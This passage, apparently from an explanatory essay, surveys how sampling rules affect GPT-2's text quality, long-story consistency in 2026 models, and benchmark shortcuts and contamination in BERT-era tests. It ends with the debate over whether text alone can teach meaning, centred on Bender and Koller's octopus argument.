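The probabilities of the first two words sum to 64%, which is below the threshold. Adding "boat" brings the total to 80%, so the nucleus has three words. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.8 gives the last column.

The size of the nucleus changes with the context, while *k* stays fixed. After "Once upon a", the model might assign "time" a probability of 95%. The nucleus would then contain only that word, but top-*k* with *k* = 2 would still sometimes pick the second most likely word. If all five words were equally likely, the nucleus would hold four of them, while top-*k* would exclude three that were as likely as the two it kept.

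### What a better rule fixed

Holtzman and colleagues tested these rules on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For each rule, they generated 5,000 continuations of web documents, each up to 200 tokens long, and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured the text's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

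| Rule | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

The same GPT-2 model produced all the machine-written text. Changing the rule for choosing each token cut the share of texts that fell into loops from about 74% to well under 1%, so the loops did not show that GPT-2 was incapable of better text. In a combined score for quality and variety, based partly on human ratings, nucleus sampling got 0.97 and plain sampling 0.67. Top-*k* sampling got 0.19 with *k* = 40, but 0.94 with *k* = 640.

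Greedy choice would be a poor rule even for a perfect model, because the most probable text is not typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence will almost never occur. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people regularly write words that are hard to predict because they avoid stating the obvious. Greedy choice can also get stuck in loops, because each time a phrase recurs, GPT-2 gives a higher probability to its recurring again.

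Plain sampling fails for a different reason. GPT-2 gives a tiny probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and these probabilities add up. If they total 2% at each step, a passage of 200 tokens has a 98% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token, and the model then has to continue from text that includes the error. In one example, a generated report about stranded whales introduced a migrating creature called the "umidauda".

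That failure comes partly from the model itself. A perfect model of web text would give nonsense almost no probability, and plain sampling from it would produce text much like the web's. Cutting off the improbable tokens works around the error without correcting it. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved that a suitable cut-off can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur at that point in the text. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues, following Sean Welleck and colleagues, that changing only how tokens are chosen leaves the underlying problem in training unsolved. Welleck and colleagues had changed the training itself to penalise repetition.

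Nucleus sampling, a better rule for choosing each word, also did little to keep GPT-2 on topic. One story began with whales and ended up being about birds. Sampling rules also can't determine facts, such as how many horns a unicorn has.

### Whether GPT-2 told better stories

*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate the effects of GPT-2's general pretraining from those of the rule for choosing each word. It compared the smallest GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters, with the Fusion Model, a network about twice that size that other researchers had designed for writing stories. Both learned from short stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, but GPT-2 had seen 45 times as much text in all. Each model then wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several values of *k*.

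GPT-2 made much better use of the prompt than the Fusion Model. See and colleagues tested whether each model assigned a human-written story a higher probability after its own prompt than after any of nine others. GPT-2 did so 80.16% of the time and the Fusion Model 39.8%, where guessing would give 10%. GPT-2 was also slightly more sensitive to the order of events. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring sentences at various points in a story, GPT-2 assigned one of the altered versions a higher probability than the original in 2.17% of cases, compared with 3.44% for the Fusion Model.

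Those tests measure the scores a model assigns to human writing. In their own writing, the two models were almost equally repetitive at any given *k*, and both came close to the human level when sampling from the whole vocabulary. See and colleagues concluded that more pretraining text was unlikely to fix repetition. The stories generated with a large *k* were varied, but they lacked common sense and were incoherent from one sentence to the next. The researchers thought progress would come from better reasoning, knowledge and planning.

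The study's findings on repetition were sound, but it provided little evidence about scaling. It had no human judges, its stories were very short, and it used only the smallest GPT-2. See and colleagues expected that larger versions might differ more. OpenAI had already reported that its 345-million-parameter version produced coherent text less easily than the full model.

### The 1,024-token window

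GPT-2 could process at most 1,024 tokens at once, or roughly 750 words, which was twice its predecessor's limit. When a text grew longer than that, the software had to drop the beginning. If a story named the heroine's brother on its first page and brought him back on its fifth, the model had to predict his name without access to the first page, and adding parameters could not fix this. The limit was tight even for amateur short stories. See and colleagues had to leave out about 29% of their collection because the prompt and story together did not fit.

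But the context window explains only errors that span long distances. The unicorn's extra horns appeared one sentence after the first, when all the earlier text was still in the window. A critic in 2019 could reasonably have expected engineering to fix the long-range errors, and GPT-3 did double the window the next year. There was less reason to expect engineering to fix the short-range ones.

### Long stories in 2026

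Today's models can write texts far longer than GPT-2 could process. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words, but many other models stopped much too early. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports the same shortfall for most of the models it covers, some of them older. The exception was a model with only 8 billion parameters, whose developers had fine-tuned it to write at length, so reaching a requested length seems to depend more on specific training than on size.

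Li and colleagues did not include repetition loops among the 19 kinds of error they looked for. The sampling methods of 2019 are still in use. In one experiment, Li and colleagues combined top-*k*, nucleus sampling and a lowered temperature, settings they describe as common in practice.

Contradictions have become rarer but not disappeared. Li and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to search each story for them. It found 0.113 per 10,000 words for GPT-5, or about one in every eleven stories, compared with 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates are probably higher, because o4-mini found only 55% of the errors the researchers had planted in test stories. Two professional web novelists did considerably worse on the same test. Still, GPT-2 could contradict itself within two sentences, and a model that usually writes 9,000 words without a detectable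 contradiction has largely overcome that fault.

The remaining errors mostly concern facts and the order of events. Contradictions about places came, on average, 31% of a story's length after the original statement, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. By then, the original statement would be outside GPT-2's context window. Current models sometimes contradict it even though it is still within theirs. In the two models that Li and colleagues examined for this, the model's probabilities were also more spread out than usual in the faulty passages, so the rule for choosing each word had more options.

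People still write more coherent stories than language models by some measures. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison of stories that people and current models wrote for the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored highest on a combined measure of coherence. They were also less predictable, which matches what Holtzman and colleagues found about human text in 2019.

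Novels are harder because each new chapter has to agree with everything before it. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested newer models on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words and found that the judges were unreliable at this length. When a judge read a whole story, the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, because it could not list them all. Wan and Chen therefore asked the judge to check the whole story but report only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words.

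In 10,000-word stories written in one go, they counted 7.96 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.29 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the judging procedures differ. The gap between the two sets of figures is large enough that neither should be read as a true error rate.

Wan and Chen then had the models write chapter by chapter and keep structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot threads. This lowered the count to 6.83 for Luna and 6.39 for DeepSeek, though a simple running summary did slightly better for Luna, at 6.65. With the notes, consistency did not get noticeably worse as stories grew to 100,000 words. *ConWriter* (2026), which also adds memory and checking to existing models, reports that errors per word do not always rise with length, although strong models still drift. But even a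 steady rate of about six contradictions per 10,000 words would leave about sixty in a full-length novel. Human novelists contradict themselves too, and a fair comparison would need the same judge's count for published books.

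## Test scores earned by shortcuts

Besides samples of text, supporters of larger models could cite scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. BERT and its successors raised these scores quickly, in some cases almost to the human level. In 2019 several groups of researchers examined how the models earned such scores and found that fine-tuned models often relied on shortcuts, meaning patterns in the questions that happen to go with the right answer.

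In one kind of benchmark, a model has to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", and a model can get this right just by checking that every word of the shorter sentence appears in the longer one. The same check gives the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". If a benchmark contains few pairs that defeat the check, a model that only compares words can score nearly as well as one that works out what the sentences mean.

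### Word overlap in inference tests

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this shortcut works in MNLI, a standard dataset with 392,702 training pairs of sentences. In 2,419 of them, the second sentence uses only words from the first. The first sentence implies the second in 2,158 of those, so a model that always said yes to such pairs would be right 89% of the time.

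They then built a test called HANS, using templates to generate 30,000 pairs. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. Each of the three gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, then tested it on HANS.

| Shortcut: a sentence implies … | Example where this is wrong | BERT's score where the shortcut is right | BERT's score where it is wrong |
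|---|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT's answer was almost always yes, so it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing whenever the right answer was no. When the subject and object had swapped places, it got none of the pairs right. People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), which suggests they were not using the shortcut.

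BERT's failure could have come from its design or from the examples in MNLI. To find out, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored almost perfectly on HANS and did no worse on MNLI. BERT might just have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. On one withheld type, its accuracy rose from 18% to 84%, but on another, where the right answer was yes, it fell from 100% to zero, probably because all the similar pairs in the added data had the answer no.

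BERT could therefore learn to do better on these sentences, but training on MNLI had done little to encourage it. Its poor results on them were a strong reason not to treat a score of 84% on MNLI as a measure of understanding, but much weaker evidence about what a larger model, or the same model with more varied training, could learn.

### Cue words in an argument test

A test of reasoning about arguments provided an even clearer example. Each question has a claim, a reason, and two possible premises, and the model must choose the premise that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right premise is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

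BERT's best run on a test of argument comprehension scored 77%, just below the 80% average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because the questions require knowledge about the world that BERT had no obvious way to learn from 1,210 training examples. They looked for words that appeared more often in right premises than in wrong ones, and the strongest such cue was "not".

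They measured each cue word with two numbers. Its coverage, ξ, is the share of questions where the word appears in only one of the two premises. Its productivity, π, is the share of those questions where that premise is the right one. Someone who follows the cue where it applies, and guesses otherwise, can expect to score

$$\xi\pi+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi)$$

Across the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, which gives an expected score of 57%, but on the test questions alone the expected score is only about 52%. So "not" alone explains little of BERT's 77%, and BERT must have combined many weaker cues. When Niven and Kao removed the claims and reasons and trained BERT on the premises alone, its best run still reached 71%, even though the questions no longer made sense.

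They then balanced the test by adding a copy of every question with the opposite claim, so that the wrong premise became the right one. Each premise was now right once and wrong once, so no word in it could help. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". Some of their reasoning is loose. The 77% was the best of 20 runs, whose median was 71%, and they accounted for the last six points of that score by adding up the gains in the best runs of separately trained models. But the result on the balanced test is hard to explain any other way, at least for a model trained on so few examples.

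One finding suggested that scaling could make the problem worse. BERT depended less on the word "not" than the simpler models did, because it had learned when to ignore it and use subtler cues. A larger model might get higher scores just by finding more shortcuts.

### Negation without fine-tuning

HANS and the argument test both involve fine-tuned models, so the shortcuts could come from the labelled examples. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested what BERT had learned from pretraining alone. Ettinger took sentences from experiments on human readers and left the last word blank. BERT should give "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is a", and "tree" a higher probability than "bird" after "A robin is not a". On simple sentences like these, both sizes of BERT preferred the true word in 100% of the positive cases and 0% of the negative ones.

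Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same weakness with a much larger set of sentences. BERT's top choice after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" was "fly". Adding a misleading word also easily changed its predictions. With "Talk?" in front of "Birds can", its top choice became "talk".

These results show that people could not treat BERT's predictions as statements of fact, but they are less clear evidence that it could not handle negation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. On a very small set of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", the larger BERT preferred the true ending in every negative case. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on simple invented statements, some containing "not".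 After pretraining alone, it was right about only 20% of new statements, but after fine-tuning on labelled true and false statements, it was right about all of them. They suspected that the rarity of negated sentences in ordinary text was part of the problem.

### How HellaSwag was built

Other researchers tried to remove the shortcuts from their tests. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gave models a description of a scene and asked them to choose what happens next from four endings. People scored 88% and the best models of the time scored below 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%.

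Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. They fine-tuned BERT on SWAG's endings without the scenes, and it still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also scrambled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%. A weak language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had mostly learned to recognise that model's style.

They built a replacement, HellaSwag, in five steps:

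1. They collected openings from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides. The real continuation of each opening is the right answer.
2. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, wrote a large number of false endings.
3. They trained BERT-Large on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from false ones, and tested it on the other 20%.
4. Wherever BERT easily spotted a false ending, a program replaced it with another. They then repeated the process with a new random split and a freshly fine-tuned BERT until its accuracy stopped falling.
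5. Crowd workers rated the endings. The researchers replaced false endings that people found realistic, and kept the 70,000 questions on which people agreed most.

The false endings that survived stay on topic but make no sense to people. One advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the finished test, even after fine-tuning on HellaSwag's training questions, while people scored 95.6%.

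The researchers also fine-tuned BERT-Large on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, where it scored 34.6%. On the questions from WikiHow, a source SWAG did not include, it scored 28%, barely better than guessing. If BERT had learned general common sense from SWAG, more of it should have carried over. Some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar material, since the WikiHow endings were also about three times as long as the video captions, but people found the WikiHow questions easier than the caption questions.

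### Whether a filtered test is fair

BERT-Large was used to help choose HellaSwag's false endings, so the test was bound to be hard for it. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that anyone can build a test on which an imperfect model scores zero by collecting enough of its mistakes. He was writing mainly about tests where people write questions to fool a particular model, and called absolute scores on those "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He added that automatic filtering can also distort scores by any amount. Marcus and Davis's collection of GPT-3's failures had the same problem, because they had dropped the prompts that a related model answered well.

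The choice of filter made a large difference in HellaSwag. On the WikiHow questions, before the human checks, BERT-Large scored 41% when it was also the filter and 63% when the filter was the smaller BERT.

The human checks also widened the gap between people and models by raising people's scores. People at first got only 60% of the video-caption questions right, and reached 94% after the researchers removed the ones that confused them. But this filtering cannot explain the whole gap, because people scored 93.5% on the WikiHow questions before it was done.

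Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem more systematically, using 18 models as filters. Stronger filters made the tests harder for the other models as well. In smaller experiments on two datasets where people had written questions to fool a model, that model did disproportionately badly. But on HellaSwag, BERT-Large still did better than every other model tested. HellaSwag was therefore good evidence that the models of 2019 had not mastered this task, but BERT's score of 47.3% does not measure how often it got everyday situations right.

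The objection is much weaker against HANS and the balanced argument test. McCoy and colleagues based HANS on a hypothesis about the training data, and Niven and Kao made the balanced test by applying the same change to every question. Neither team chose questions by checking which ones BERT got wrong.

Bowman also complained that researchers kept citing old failures as if they applied to current models. He looked at ten papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. On one test of common sense, BERT had done slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%. Critics who cited BERT's failures in 2019 were describing one of the best models available, but by 2021 those failures were weak evidence of what the best models could do.

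### What changed with few-shot prompting

GPT-3 weakened the original complaint because it could attempt a task without fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on MNLI's 392,702 labelled pairs has plenty of opportunity to learn their quirks, but one shown 16 random pairs in a prompt has almost none. Only 0.6% of MNLI's pairs have the word overlap that McCoy and colleagues studied, so about nine in ten such prompts would not include any of those pairs.

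In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), Si, Gan and colleagues tested this with a later version of GPT-3. They gave it 16 examples from an ordinary dataset, then questions designed to defeat shortcuts. They compared it with BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, both of which they had fine-tuned on the full datasets. The tests included HANS and PAWS, in which the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing and word overlap is again misleading.

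| Model | MNLI | HANS | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (340 million parameters), fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa (354 million), fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3, 16 examples | 77.6% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 73.7% |

GPT-3 scored only 2.3 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, while the fine-tuned models scored 12 to 15 points lower. GPT-3's drop was smaller mainly because it did worse on MNLI, and RoBERTa still scored higher on HANS. GPT-3 did have a large advantage on PAWS. The fine-tuned BERT in this comparison did much better on HANS than the smaller BERT of 2019, which averaged about 55%, so the larger BERT was not more dependent on this particular shortcut.

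The original GPT-3 had been a less convincing answer to the critics. It scored 79.3% on HellaSwag with a few examples in the prompt, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that it did little better than chance on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people had written to fool earlier models.

Shortcuts can also get into the prompt. *DecodingTrust* (2023) describes an experiment in which the worked examples contained patterns, like those in HANS, that happened to match the answers. Some of these patterns misled both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though GPT-4 less often, and others had little effect. Few-shot prompting gives a model fewer examples from which to pick up a misleading pattern, but badly chosen examples can reintroduce one.

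### Test questions in the training text

The move away from fine-tuning made overlap between training data and benchmarks a more important problem. GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the public web, where many benchmarks are posted, sometimes with their answers. A model that was trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out.

OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Its researchers instead searched for test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. On a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions. They then compared GPT-3's score on each full test with its score on the unflagged questions.

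Removing the questions flagged as matching the training text made a negligible difference to most of GPT-3's scores, and many of the matches were harmless. For three reading-comprehension tests, the passages the researchers checked were in the training text, but the questions and answers were not. The clearest real leak involved the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The training text contained 132 of them, and GPT-3's score was 2.6% lower without the flagged ones. This was a serious attempt to measure the problem, but matching exact words misses questions that someone has reworded or translated. The researchers also acknowledged that the unflagged questions could have been easier, which would have hidden any boost from the leaked ones.

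Testers can also check for memorisation by altering the questions. A model that has memorised an answer may get the original question right and a reworded version wrong. But this may also happen with a model that has never seen the question, if the new wording is harder for it, so testers also need to know how hard the altered questions are for people.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues deleted the openings of HellaSwag's questions, or replaced them with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, leaving only the endings to choose from. About 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. In one set-up, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 84% with the openings and 62% without them, while guessing would score 25%. More than half of the model's advantage over guessing therefore did not depend on the situation it was supposed to be reasoning about.

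Chizhov and colleagues blame flaws in the questions rather than leaks. They used another model to check the whole public test set, and it found spelling or grammar mistakes in the false endings of 69% of the questions and in the right endings of 24%. One false ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". BERT could not reliably tell such text from human writing in 2019, but newer models can. Leaks could still contribute, because the right endings to the WikiHow questions come from public web pages, and a model trained on those pages may rate the right endings as more likely whether or not it is given the opening.

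HellaSwag thus developed much the same fault it was meant to correct in SWAG. Zellers and colleagues had expected that future models might find new patterns in it, and recommended building a new version each time, using the best available models to write and filter the endings. But in 2025, developers were still reporting new models' scores on the 2019 questions.

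## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They cited BERT's failures on HANS and the balanced argument test as warnings, but their claim did not depend on those results. The shortcut studies had tested particular models on particular kinds of sentence, whereas Bender and Koller meant their argument to apply to any such system, including future ones, regardless of its design or how much text it was trained on.

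### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, which are the purposes people have when they speak, then meaning is a set of pairs:

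$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Each pair matches an expression with an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means working back from it to the intent. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and a listener who understands knows that. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as bank accounts or an imaginary world.

The conventional meaning of an expression is what stays the same whenever people use it. "Open the window!" is always a request to open a window, but which window depends on the occasion. Listeners start from the conventional meaning and use what they know about the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

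The argument has four steps:

1. A language model learns only by predicting text, so all its training data is form.
2. Intents and conventional meanings both connect form to something outside language.
3. Data that contains only the form does not carry enough information to learn that connection.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn either kind of meaning.

Bender and Koller compare the model to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. Connecting words to things outside text is called grounding. Most of the later dispute concerns the third step, which also contradicts Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would amount to understanding.

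### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

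Bender and Koller think the octopus might manage small talk, which is mostly social and only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. It may have noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because A assumes that anyone who writes English means something by it.

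Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus cannot connect the words with bears or sticks. The bear eats A, but Bender and Koller write that the octopus would otherwise have been found out at this point.

Bender and Koller also describe two thought experiments that require less ingenuity from the learner. In one, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model sees no inputs or outputs and has no software for running programs. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, so they ask the model to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests "ridiculous"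 and say that this is their point, because the training data lacks what the model would need.

### Definition, argument and prediction

Different parts of this case need different kinds of reply.

| Part of the case | Kind of statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning is the relation between expressions and speakers' intents. | Definition | A better account of what "meaning" should cover |
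| A language model's training data contains only form. | Factual premise | Text that includes some of what it is about, such as programs printed with their results |
| Form does not carry enough information to learn meaning. | Argument | A way to recover meaning, or most of it, from text |
| A text-trained system will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. | Prediction | Long, unrestricted conversations in which nobody can tell the system from a person |
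| No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals". | Prediction | A pure language model that can |

The last prediction comes from an appendix. In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 two prompts, one an addition problem and the other about a bear, and printed the first five continuations of each. GPT-2 answered the addition problem with seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". For the bear, GPT-2 suggested punching it with a stick and running to the store, or strapping the sticks to one's chest.

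The prediction about arithmetic was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020, because GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers. The web contains enough worked sums to learn from, but a model that learns addition from them has still learned it from text.

The bear prompt is a less useful test. Gwern Branwen tried it on GPT-3 and, with some coaxing, got reasonable advice. But park services publish advice about bears, so GPT-3 may have been reproducing it. Trying the same prompt on a model from 2026 would prove even less, because the octopus story has been online for six years and developers now train models to give helpful answers. A fair test would use an emergency that nobody has written about. The household puzzles of Marcus and Davis came closer, and by 2022 a text-only version of GPT-3 could solve some of them.

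Bender and Koller also leave themselves a way to discount success. They acknowledge that a system trained separately on text in two languages, with no translated examples, might learn to translate as well as ordinary translation software, and that this would seem to contradict them. They suggest the right conclusion might then be that accurate translation does not require understanding. If every success can be discounted this way, the thesis cannot be used to predict what models can do.

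### Perception, action and other people

Two other papers from 2020 reached similar conclusions without claiming that learning meaning from text alone is impossible in principle. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) began with a saying common in language-processing courses, "You can't learn language from the radio", and argued that researchers were treating the internet as a bigger radio. It described five "world scopes" from which a system could learn: a small collection of text, the whole internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. Most research at the time was at the second scope.

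They gave examples of what each stage should add. A system that knows only text may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how they compare in texture or how easily they deform. A system that also learns from video might judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel. They expected even that system to fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown either. These claims are easier to test than Bender and Koller's because they concern what a system can answer. They are also more likely to be proved wrong, since people write a great deal about the weight and feel of ordinary objects, and a system might learn the answers from that text.

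Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, asked whether language models could serve as theories of how people represent words. They listed five things that word meanings let people do:

- describe what they see
- choose words to suit a goal
- carry out requests
- understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- change their beliefs when told something

Lake and Murphy found that the models of 2020 were fairly good at judging which words are similar, but too weakly tied to perception and to the goals and beliefs that people express. They made no claim about all future models, and said that engineers might not need humanlike meanings for many applications.

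Not every critic of GPT-2 agreed. In a footnote to his essay in The Gradient, Marcus called it "absurd" to excuse GPT-2 on the ground that it had only text and no images. He wrote that people understand text without pictures all the time, and gave the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" as an example. The story shows that a reader can understand a sentence without a picture, but that reader already knows about babies and shoes from experience, so it doesn't show that anyone could learn what the words mean from text alone.

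Bender and Koller based their claims about how people learn language on studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person who played with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. Bender and Koller concluded that children do not learn meaning from form alone and that "we should not expect machines to do so either". This does not follow, because a machine might learn in a way that children don't. The television studies also suggest that the missing ingredient is interaction with other people rather than pictures, which television already provides.

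### How much grounding a learner needs

Bender and Koller's paper won an award at its conference and started a long online discussion. Julian Michael analysed that discussion, including remarks by both authors, in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). In the discussion, Bender wrote that the story was meant to show what is missing from a model's input, rather than to settle whether the octopus could fool A. Koller predicted that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had only form. Michael noted that this prediction is weak. Koller claimed only that the system will fail some test, so passing any particular test cannot refute him.

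Michael also questioned the inference that meaning cannot be learned because it is not in the data. Statistical methods often recover causes that were never directly observed. He imagined an octopus that has learned from text where every colour word falls on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out) without knowing what any of the words refer to. When it swims ashore and A shows it examples of both ends of each scale, it can pick out lavender without ever having been shown it. Michael thought it must have learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

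Bender granted that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle learn a great deal from the structure of language. Text may therefore teach such a learner much about meaning, and the remaining dispute is over how large that toehold must be.

In the Java example, the training data may already contain some grounding. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right result. A test might assert that a function called `double`, given 4, returns 8. Bender and Koller accepted that such tests give partial grounding, but thought that developers would have to equip the model to recognise them. Michael replied that ordinary training already does this. When the preceding text contains the function and the first half of the assertion, the next token is the function's result, so predicting it well requires working out what the program does.

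Michael thought the argument was still valuable in other ways. Training on web text does not teach a model to separate true statements from popular beliefs or things often reported in the news, so its developers must still find a way to specify that they want the truth. And an octopus that can only listen may mistake a correlation for a cause, a mistake that is harder to correct without being able to intervene and see what happens.

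### What can be proved about learning from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the unit-test reply. They imagined a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, which is more information than any real text would provide. The learner must represent each expression so that someone can tell from the representations, in any context and without further checks, whether two expressions are equal.

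Their first theorem shows that the learner can succeed with a finite number of questions if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic, where 2 + 6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, finds the first one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's representation. Two expressions have equal values exactly when they get the same position.

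Their second theorem concerns languages in which values depend on context. Each program in their example contains a number *n* and checks whether *n* is less than a hidden number *m*, which is the same throughout the language and may be infinite. The learner has to work out when this check has the same value as "True". Suppose *m* is infinite, so the check is always true, and the learner has asked finitely many questions, none with *n* larger than 1,000. It would have received the same answers if *m* were 1,001. It must therefore represent the check in the same way in both cases, although in the second case the check is false once *n* reaches 1,001. The same problem arises with any finite set of questions, because *m* could always be larger than every number the learner has tried.

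The proof is sound, but it shows little about language models because it requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many cases. As Merrill and colleagues note, if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find the hidden number by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. Someone experimenting with a physical machine that might or might not stop one day would face the same difficulty, so the obstacle is having finite evidence as much as being limited to text. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder than code.

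### Meaning as relations between concepts

Others objected to the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts. Their main example is a postage stamp. People would recognise a stamp even if it were made of clear glass, were larger than a house, or existed only online, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Words such as "justice" have no object to point at, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" even though none exists.

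On this view, finding out what a model means by a word requires examining how its internal states relate to one another. Knowing that it was trained on text is not enough. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains clues to these relations because human concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity. They concede that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but deny that it lacks all of it.

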